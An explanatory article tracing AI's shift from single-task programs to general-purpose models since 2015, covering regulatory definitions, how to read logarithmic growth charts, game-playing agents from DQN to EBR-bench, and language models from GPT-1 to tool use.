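# The shift from narrow to general-purpose AI since 2015, and how its pace is measured

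## The claim that AI has become general, and how to read a chart of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence. In 2015 most working AI products had a single purpose. One program ranked web pages, another scored loan applications, and neither could do the other's task. DeepMind, a laboratory in London, was then developing AlphaGo, a program that could only play the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five.

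The leading products of 2026 look broader. In June, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reproduces the company's list of this one model's strengths: software engineering, knowledge work, vision, scientific research and "many other areas". A September update improved its coding and its handling of multi-step office work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) describes Gemini Omni as a model that accepts any mix of images, audio, video and text and initially generates video. These descriptions come from the sellers, but any user can check the products' breadth.

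Opinion among researchers changed late. In September 2021, the study panel of AI100, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, still wrote in *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that "all of today's state-of-the-art AI applications are examples of narrow AI". The panel singled out the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, as a promising route to more general systems. It noted that a trained transformer could reach top results on difficult tasks immediately or after a little extra training (fine-tuning), but it still classed those results as narrow AI.

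Just over three years later, the label's meaning had changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted a model as general-purpose if developers can adapt it to a wide variety of tasks, even when they have adapted it mainly to a few. The difference between 2021 and 2025 is therefore only partly a change in the machines, since the definition changed too.

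### Five claims in one sentence

"AI has become general" can mean at least five things:

1. One method works on many tasks.
2. One trained model does many tasks.
3. Performance on those tasks is rising.
4. The rate of improvement is itself rising.
5. More people use the result.

AlphaGo shows that a general method can produce a narrow model. Its successors needed fewer example games from humans and less built-in knowledge of Go, and eventually they did not need to be given the rules. But each trained player could still play only its own game, which is why the AI100 panel called the method general and the player narrow. Researchers test whether a method is general by using the same recipe to train a new model on a new task, and whether a model is general by giving the same trained model a new request.

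Neither experiment measures improvement, which requires giving comparable tests to successive models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that around the end of 2025, AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. These two measurements show a rise, but showing that the rise is speeding up would take at least three, on a scale whose units stay the same size throughout. Researchers dispute whether capability has a natural unit at all.

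User numbers measure how widely AI is used, not how general it is. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But narrow AI can also be very popular. Search engines already had an enormous number of users in 2015, and the same report's glossary lists the ranking of web search results as narrow AI.

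### The terms, and a case the definitions do not settle

A narrow AI system is one built or trained for a single task or a few closely related tasks. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks without being retrained for each. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform, while capability is how difficult a task it can do, as estimated by a test. A chess program has superhuman capability but almost no generality. The best language model of about 2019 was closer to the opposite. It would produce text on any subject, but by Bengio's account it could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or always count to ten.

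Task-specific and general-purpose AI differ first in how they are trained. In the older, task-specific procedure, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, developers start from a task, collect examples with known right answers, and train a system to reproduce those answers in the hope that it will also get new cases right. Developers of a general-purpose language model start without such a task. They hide words in a vast quantity of text and train the model to predict them, which is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the answers. The model develops an internal representation of language that is useful for translation, summarization, programming and much else. Wang and colleagues treat self-supervised training as the most distinctive mark of general-purpose AI, while acknowledging that there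 is no consensus on the terms. BERT, an early language model, was also trained this way but could not write fluent new text.

Developers test a credit-scoring program by holding back some of the known cases and checking its predictions against them, so the test closely resembles the job. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, so evaluators fall back on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Wang and colleagues call the link between benchmark results and performance on particular real tasks often quite tenuous. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When the best systems all score 97 or 98 per cent, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish those systems, and a chart of the scores goes flat whether or not the models are still improving.

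A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results), to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. These models use more computation to answer, so a chart of training computation doesn't show part of what makes them better.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as one that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition doesn't specify how much generality is significant. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not yet reached the market.

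The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added an indicative test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, must exceed 10²³, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission favours language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. A model is narrow even at 10²⁴ FLOP if it only transcribes speech, and a model that fails the test still counts if, exceptionally, it is general. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

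Bengio's definition is wider. It requires AI to perform a wide variety of tasks, in any medium, and expressly includes AI that performs sufficiently distinct tasks within one domain, such as structural biology. The 2026 edition lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, among its examples.

ESM3 plainly meets Bengio's definition of general-purpose AI, but whether it meets the EU's is less clear. ESM3 is a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that work with a protein's sequence of building blocks, its three-dimensional shape and its function. A user supplies any part of this and the model fills in the rest. It can invent new proteins, predict how a known one folds, find a sequence that would fold into a wanted shape, and label what a protein does. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with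 Systemic Risk*, found that the EU texts conflict on how to classify it. One explanatory recital of the Act suggests that large self-supervised models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) should count, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But the next recital's examples are text, audio, images and video. The Commission's guidelines tip the balance against counting ESM3, since it neither reads nor writes human language and the listed exclusions include models of "physical systems".

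*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) puts the training compute for the large version of ESM3 at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues give about the same figure for the smallest version, which looks like a mistake. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and their figure of 771 billion units, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well under the threshold unless training went over the data many times.

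Hopkins sees two ways to bring such models under the Act. The Commission could read "language" to include the language of proteins, or it could use its own exception for models that are general despite failing the test. The exception is the better argument, because the Commission justified the language criterion by what models can do with language, and protein sequences are not an ordinary means of communication. But the exception leaves "significant generality" undefined. A protein chemist would consider folding prediction and protein design different tasks, while an official thinking of chatbots may consider them one. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 in a single "general-purpose" category with frontier language models (those among the most capable at their release), so the number of general-purpose models depends on who classifies them. Formal measures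 of generality are meant to replace such judgements with a number. The dispute hardly matters for large language models, since they qualify under all of these definitions.

### How a logarithmic scale works

Claims about the pace of AI are usually presented on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. On an ordinary, linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts. To compare the two scales, we can draw a quantity that doubles at every step from 1 to 1,024 on two charts, each 100 millimetres tall.

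| Step | Value | Height on a linear axis (mm) | Height on a logarithmic axis (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1 | 50 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.3 | 60 |
| 7 | 128 | 12.5 | 70 |
| 8 | 256 | 25 | 80 |
| 9 | 512 | 50 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 100 |

On the linear chart, the first seven points lie in the bottom 7 millimetres, and little seems to happen until the end. On the logarithmic chart, every doubling adds 10 millimetres, and the points form a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. An upward bend means the growth rate is rising, and a downward bend means it is falling, though the quantity may still be growing. The series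 100, 200, 300, 400 gains the same amount at each step, but it flattens on a logarithmic axis because the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33.

"Accelerating" is therefore ambiguous. Steady exponential growth accelerates on a linear axis, because each step adds more than the one before, but not on a logarithmic axis, where it appears as a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is evidence of fast growth, but not of a rising growth rate.

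Charts of training computation use a logarithmic scale because the values span such a wide range. By Bengio's figure, training a leading model at the end of 2024 took roughly 10 billion times as much computation as in 2010. If a linear chart showed the later model as a column ten metres high, the earlier model's column would be a nanometre high, the width of a few atoms. Ten billion is about 33 doublings, or one every five months over fourteen years.

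Dividing 12 by the doubling time in months and raising 2 to that power gives the yearly multiple. For a doubling time of 7 months, that is 2 to the power 1.71, or about 3.3.

| Doubling time | Multiple after one year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 35 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 147 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 |

The conversion also works in reverse, from growth to doubling time. The length of programming tasks rose from under ten minutes to half an hour in a year, which is at least a tripling, so the doubling time over that year was under eight months. The table also shows why a modest disagreement about slope matters. Lines for doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months can both look steep on a page, but after three years their values differ by a factor of 29.

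The logarithmic scale hides the absolute size of each increase. In the doubling series, the last step adds 512, more than all the earlier steps together, but it gets the same 10 millimetres as the step from 1 to 2. Absolute size matters if the quantity is money or electricity, because somebody has to supply the additional 512 units.

Error bars shrink in the same way on a logarithmic chart. Suppose every measurement could be wrong by a factor of two either way. Around the value 2 the bar runs from 1 to 4, and around 512 it runs from 256 to 1,024. Both bars are 20 millimetres long on the chart, but the first covers 3 units and the second 768. To judge how precisely the latest value is known, a reader needs the numbers at the two ends of the bar, not its length. The same error affects dates less. With a 7-month doubling time, a measurement that is double the true value puts a milestone 7 months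 too early.

### Exponential or S-shaped

Few things grow exponentially forever. A common alternative is the S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then levels off. If E is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached and K is the ceiling, the S-curve's value is about E ÷ (1 + E/K).

If the doubling series had a ceiling of 2,000, it would follow an S-curve instead of an exponential. When the exponential reaches 64, the S-curve is at 62, a gap of half a millimetre on the logarithmic chart. When the exponential reaches 1,024, the S-curve is at 677, a third of the way to its ceiling, but the gap is still only 6 millimetres, too small to see if the error bars span a factor of two. Three doublings later, the exponential is at 8,192 and the S-curve at about 1,600. The two are then easy to tell apart, but growth has already been slowing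 for some time. Many precise measurements can reveal the slowdown somewhat sooner, but in the early part of the curve there is almost nothing to detect.

Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the bend by only 3.3 doublings, which is under two years if the doubling time is 7 months.

Predicting whether growth will slow therefore requires evidence about its causes, which the chart doesn't contain. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow because data or energy run short, continue at its recent rate, or speed up sharply because AI systems start to accelerate AI research. All three are compatible with a straight line up to the present.

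A series of S-curves can also add up to a straight line, if a new source of growth takes over as an old one slows. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI. Earlier gains came largely from initially training bigger models with more data and computation. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from further training after that stage and from extra computation when the models are used. A limit on any one of these sources would bend the overall line only if the others failed to make up the difference.

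## Game-playing programs, from one game to hundreds of tasks

The year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. DeepMind used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for every game. But it trained a new network for each one, starting from random numbers, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

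Each network received the pixels on the screen and estimated the total points that would follow each possible joystick action. Training moved each estimate towards a target, which was the points the action earned immediately plus 0.99 times the network's highest estimate for the next screen. If an action earned 1 point and the highest estimate for the next screen was 10, the target was 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training raised an estimate of 9. Earlier Atari programs had mostly relied on features that people designed, but DQN learned from the pixels without any built-in description of objects such as balls and paddles.

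DeepMind scored the results on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100. If random play earns 200 points and the tester earns 1,200, a network that earns 950 scores 75. DQN scored above 75 on 29 of the 49 games. It failed almost completely at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. It also learned slowly. Each network played for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the tester practised for about two hours per game.

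### What people stopped supplying

AlphaGo's developers gave it far more information about Go than DQN had about its games. They trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from online games, and fed it hand-designed measurements of the board, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. The program then improved by playing against itself. It also had the rules of Go, which it needed to look ahead by trying a move, working out the resulting position, estimating who was winning and repeating the process.

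AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and learned without human games or the hand-designed measurements. At each turn, its network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search through the likely continuations usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner, which improved later searches. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

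Later that year DeepMind ran the same loop on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and called the result AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero could use each Go position as eight training examples, because rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The developers had to remove this shortcut because it doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. In a 1,000-game match with Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

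MuZero (2019) looked ahead using a learned network instead of the game's rules. For each imagined move, the network predicted the points gained, the likely winner and the promising replies, which was enough to choose a move without reconstructing the board. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It still relied on the rules indirectly, because it learned from real games in which other software enforced them and listed the legal moves in the current position.

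| System | What the tasks shared | What DeepMind trained afresh | What people no longer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Design and learning procedure | A network for each of 49 games | Features of each game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing, since it had one task | Networks for Go | (Human games, Go features and rules all still needed) |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Nothing, since it had one task | A network for Go | Human games and Go features |
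| AlphaZero (2017) | Algorithm and design | A network for each of 3 games | The shortcut specific to Go |
| MuZero (2019) | Algorithm | A network for each of 60 games | Rules for looking ahead |
| Gato (2022) | One trained network | Nothing for its 604 training tasks | A separate network for each task |

A single network could already play many games before Gato. In 2018 Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind trained one on 57 Atari games, and its median score was above the human level. Their main difficulty was that games with big scores dominated training, so they rescaled the points to give every game similar weight. But all 57 games ran on the same console with the same controls.

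### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (2022), by Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights.

Gato's design came from language models, which already handled many kinds of text. Reed and colleagues converted all the data into one long sequence of tokens, or numbered units. Each word fragment, button press or robot joint angle became a token, and the network took in images as small square patches. They trained a transformer to predict the next token, counting errors only on text and actions, the outputs it would have to produce. Gato could receive a short demonstration at the start of a task, and it used this context to determine whether to produce words, button presses or forces for a robot's joints.

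Most of Gato's examples of control came from specialist programs, many of which DeepMind had trained for a single task. In this respect Gato reversed the trend from AlphaGo to MuZero, because it again relied on copying existing players. DeepMind therefore first needed a general method for training good specialists on hundreds of different tasks, or Gato would have had little to copy.

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, again with random play as zero. Half is a low threshold, and the "expert" was usually the program that had supplied the examples, not a person. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version of the same design that DeepMind trained only on Atari did so on 44. Training on many kinds of task therefore lowered Atari performance, at least for a network of 1.2 billion parameters, which was small even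 in 2022. DeepMind had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's developers, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the remaining work was mostly to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient. The results gave some support for this, since the largest of three Gato models did best. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed that scale was enough, and pointed to elementary errors in Gato's own sample outputs. Other sceptics doubted that Gato was one general system in any meaningful sense, because a network can hold hundreds of skills without any of them benefiting from the others.

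A count of tasks can't settle that argument, because 604 separate skills and one shared skill with 604 uses would give the same total. It does show that DeepMind had a method that worked across dozens of games in 2015, seven years before it had one trained network that could do a wide range of tasks, in 2022. The gap is a little over three years if 57 games on one console count as a wide range.

### Did learning one task help with another?

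If skills overlap, a network trained on many tasks should learn a new one from fewer examples than an untrained network needs. Reed and colleagues tested this by holding four tasks out of Gato's training and then giving it a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training helped with balancing a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly job and a foraging task in a 3D maze. It did not help with the Atari game Boxing, whose screen looks unlike almost everything else in the training data. On a real robot, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in about 50 per cent of attempts, against 49 per cent for an earlier specialist model, so its broader training neither hurt nor helped much there.

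Robotics soon gave better evidence. *RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to 253 robot tasks. DeepMind trained the full agent on 240 of them and fine-tuned it on the other 13, using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real-world task. After fine-tuning, RoboCat could also practise a new task by itself, and its developers added recordings of this practice to the next version's training data. DeepMind reported that an early version succeeded 36 per cent of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and that the final version, which had more varied training, more than doubled that rate.

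The clearest test of transfer came in 2024, when DeepMind trained SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, on nine games at once. It outperformed agents trained on only one of them. DeepMind also left out each game in turn. On average, an agent trained on the others did nearly as well on the missing game as an agent trained on that game alone. This is hard to explain if the agent learned each game's skills separately. But the games had a lot in common, which made transfer easier. They all had a 3D view, keyboard and mouse controls, and English instructions such as "chop down the tree". Boxing shared much less with Gato's other training tasks. Transfer seems to depend on how much the tasks overlap, and training on many tasks doesn't guarantee it.

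### General-purpose models as players

More recent agents start with a general-purpose model, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a tree is or what an axe is for. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that sees the screen, works the keyboard and mouse, and can discuss its plans with the user. DeepMind trained it further on a collection of games and tested it on others, including the Viking survival game ASKA. It did markedly better in these unfamiliar games than the first SIMA. It could also practise in a new game without human examples, with Gemini proposing the tasks and grading the attempts. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent still had a short memory and struggled with long, multi-step tasks.

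By late 2026, general-purpose models could win a difficult strategy game without such special preparation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, report results on Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting up a tower. The models must click the right things on the screen and play unaided for long stretches. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, won 20 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

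Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old and people have written a lot about it, which gave the models an advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 per cent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top human players win about 95 per cent. Knowledge of the old game therefore can't account for all of the models' skill.

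A program as narrow as AlphaGo has done much better at the original. In *Amber Eye*, the hobbyist 8e9f describes training a network from scratch on a desktop computer with AlphaZero's method. After about a month and 13.8 million games, it won 90 of 100 runs at top difficulty with one of the game's characters. The comparison with Astra is loose, because Amber Eye connected directly to the game through software and could examine 262,000 positions before each move. Still, DeepMind's method has spread to a card game it was never designed for and to a developer who admits to knowing little about deep learning.

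### Learning a new game by playing it

DQN and Amber Eye improved by playing, and developers can train a general-purpose model on a game in the same way. Improvement during training does not show whether a finished model will get better at an unfamiliar game while people are using it. Learning during use matters more for work, because an assistant that could do it would not need its developers to anticipate every task.

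EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains the choice. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to know it from training. It consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision is not much of a handicap, and it rewards both long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. The test covers the first five days of the game's story and has 21 objectives. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play through the five days once.

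In the original version, a model played this segment 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and it could keep notes. It was told that only the last fifth of its games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all completed far fewer objectives than an expert human, who completed 20. Newer models scored higher than those from a year earlier only because they started with higher scores.

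Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. A random player loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about 5 rounds a day, while an expert loses 0.6 and lasts about 15. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, about a quarter of the way from random to expert play. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck may let a player complete twice as many objectives as the worst. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

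Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had trained on, but said that a better set-up might bring out more ability. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that an outside auditor, Generality Labs, praised the game as a test but found that the memory set-up held the models back. When a model's working text grows too long, software compresses it into a summary, and specific lessons survive only if the model has written them down. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditor wanted the test to force agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

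It did introduce a better measure of learning. A model now plays ten games and is scored on the better of the last two. Separately, it plays only two games, with instructions to do as well as it can immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two scores, which separates learning from initial skill in a way that a single high score cannot. Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each, though two dropped out early. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives.

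GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on over half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists the benchmark researcher's reports. The best human participant had used the same card, and Epoch AI accepts that the approach was legitimate, but it banned the card in September because the trick bypassed the planning that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The ban barely affected several other leading models, none of which had worked out how to use the card fully. Astra also succeeded on other unfamiliar games, scoring 62.7 per cent on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

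In the July audit, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, however, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou then identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

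The human comparison is not exact. Nobody can make a person forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measures human learning as the gain from the first two games to the final two. People knew that their first games would not count and may have tried less hard in them, which would make human learning look larger than it was. If so, the gap in learning between people and the models is smaller than measured.

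The models in EBR-bench keep the same weights throughout and carry their lessons forward in notes and summaries, whereas DQN's weights changed as it played. Some of these models now improve within ten playthroughs, which would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, compared with DQN's 38 days of play on a much simpler game. But a new copy of the model starts again as a beginner unless it receives the notes.

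## Language models, from one model per task to one model for most

Gato's training method came from language models, which had already gone through a similar change. In 2018 the best language systems needed a separately trained copy for each task. By 2020 OpenAI had one model that could translate, answer trivia questions and unscramble words without retraining, although it performed worse than specialized models on many of these tasks.

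### One pretrained model, many fine-tuned copies

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) describes the two stages in which OpenAI trained the first GPT in 2018. The first stage, pretraining, used more than 7,000 unpublished books. Given a stretch of text, the model assigned a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusted the weights to raise the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over all the books. A correct token given a probability of 50 per cent adds −0.7 to this sum and one given 1 per cent adds −4.6, so training corrects the model most strongly where it gave the correct token a low probability.

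In the second stage, fine-tuning, the researchers added a small output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples of one task. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two sentences with a marker in between and trained the network to label the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For each new task they started again from the pretrained weights. GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems designed for the specific task. It did worse than an earlier model on one of the smallest datasets, which had 2,490 examples, scoring 56 per cent against 61.7.

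Google's BERT followed within months. GPT-1 predicted each word from the words before it, whereas BERT learned to fill in the 15 per cent of tokens hidden during training, using the text on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported record results on 11 tasks and a score of 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests on which GPT-1 had scored 72.8. Fine-tuning BERT for a new task took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors, but every task still ended up with its own model. A copy tuned to find answers in a passage could not sort film reviews into good and bad.

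Each copy also needed labelled data, usually thousands of examples or more. People can collect that many for spam filtering, but hardly for every odd request an office worker might make in a day.

### Stating the task in words

GPT-2 (2019) performed tasks without being fine-tuned for each one. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". A narrow expert estimates P(output | input). A general system has to estimate P(output | input, task), because the same paragraph might need translating, summarizing or correcting. The paper pointed out that ordinary language can specify the task as well as the input, and that web pages already contain many demonstrations of tasks. In one page from GPT-2's training data, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says that the French "parfum"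 is somewhat better. To predict "parfum" well, a model has to have learned a little French.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 8 million web pages by following links that users of the forum Reddit had rated well. They trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on these pages and tested it without further training. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. Without this hint, the average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so the hint did steer the model toward summarizing. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. On a reading test called CoQA, GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale that measures overlap with the correct answers, while a fine-tuned system based on BERT scored nearly 89. The researchers judged this kind of performance "far from use-able".

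GPT-3 (2020) was built in nearly the same way as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it under three conditions, keeping its weights fixed in all of them. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

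| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, many examples | Best fine-tuned specialist at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | Over 90 |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | Below 71.2 |

GPT-3 beat the specialist models at trivia and came within about 6 points of them at reading. It was weak on several other tests, including some that ask whether one sentence follows from another, the task for which GPT-1's developers had trained a separate copy of their model. Larger models often benefited more from examples in the prompt. Some test questions had leaked into the training data, but according to OpenAI's analysis this had little effect on most scores.

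### Why predicting text teaches other tasks

In the prompt "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Australia: Canberra. Turkey:", the first two pairs fit two rules, since Paris and Tokyo are each both the capital and the largest city. Canberra is Australia's capital but not its largest city, so a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent under the capital rule and 1 per cent under the largest-city rule. If the model gave the two rules equal odds before "Canberra" appeared, the odds afterwards would be 90 to 1 for the capital rule, or about 99 per cent, and the likely continuation would be "Ankara". If the prompt had "Sydney" instead, the same model with the same weights should continue with "Istanbul".

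The model can name capitals without being trained specifically for that task. Pretraining leads the model to store facts about cities, because these facts help predict text. It also leads the model to recognize the kind of list it is continuing, because lists usually go on as they began.

The calculation is a small version of the explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Documents tend to stay on one subject and in one format, so a model predicts them better if it infers what the earlier parts have in common. The researchers generated an artificial dataset with this property and trained small networks on it. The networks learned from examples in a prompt and shared some oddities with large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. This shows that training on long, coherent documents can be enough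 to produce the ability, but not that GPT-3 acquired it the same way.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. In their tests, it could often do tasks that were unlikely to appear in web text, such as using an invented word in a sentence after being given one definition. But dictionaries and textbooks are full of definitions followed by example sentences, so the format was familiar even though the word was new. If recognition explains most of the ability, the range of tasks a model can do depends on how much of human activity people have written down.

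### From prompts to instructions, images and tools

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text, so it could follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper, instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People first wrote example answers for it to imitate. They then compared several of its outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict which output people would prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the second network scored highly. The architecture didn't change. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size.

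OpenAI applied much the same training to conversation in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Users no longer had to write a prompt whose most likely continuation was what they wanted.

GPT-4 accepted images alongside text in 2023, and a year later GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in one network. Developers also connected models to tools such as web search and calculators. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. An agent repeats this many times to pursue a goal. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending mouse movements and keystrokes.

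Tools make it harder to say what one model can do. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a language model with a calculator is a system that multiplies reliably, even if the model alone cannot.

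A systematic review traces how the meaning of "AI model" changed. It covers 37 studies, selected from 896 academic records, and a separate set of over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Definitions from 2016 to 2020 mostly described statistical tools for particular tasks. In 2021 the term "foundation model" introduced the idea of a model that developers pretrain on large amounts of data and then fine-tune for many uses. General-purpose models entered formal regulation in 2023 and 2024 with the EU's AI Act.

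Definitions lagged the technology by some years. Those from 2021 still described fine-tuning as the way to adapt a model to new tasks, a year after GPT-3 had shown an alternative. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that the changes came after technical developments, not from deliberate refinement. However, thirty-seven studies spread over a decade are weak evidence for exact dates, and old senses survived alongside new ones. A 2022 international standard still defined a model as a representation of something else, such as a process or a body of data. Sun and colleagues find it hard to say what a chatbot represents, and suggest that it is an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant.

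### Mathematics, from specialist systems to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a convenient test of the shift to general-purpose AI because its marking scheme existed long before anyone considered having a computer compete. School students from around the world attempt six problems worth 7 points each, in two 4.5-hour sessions.

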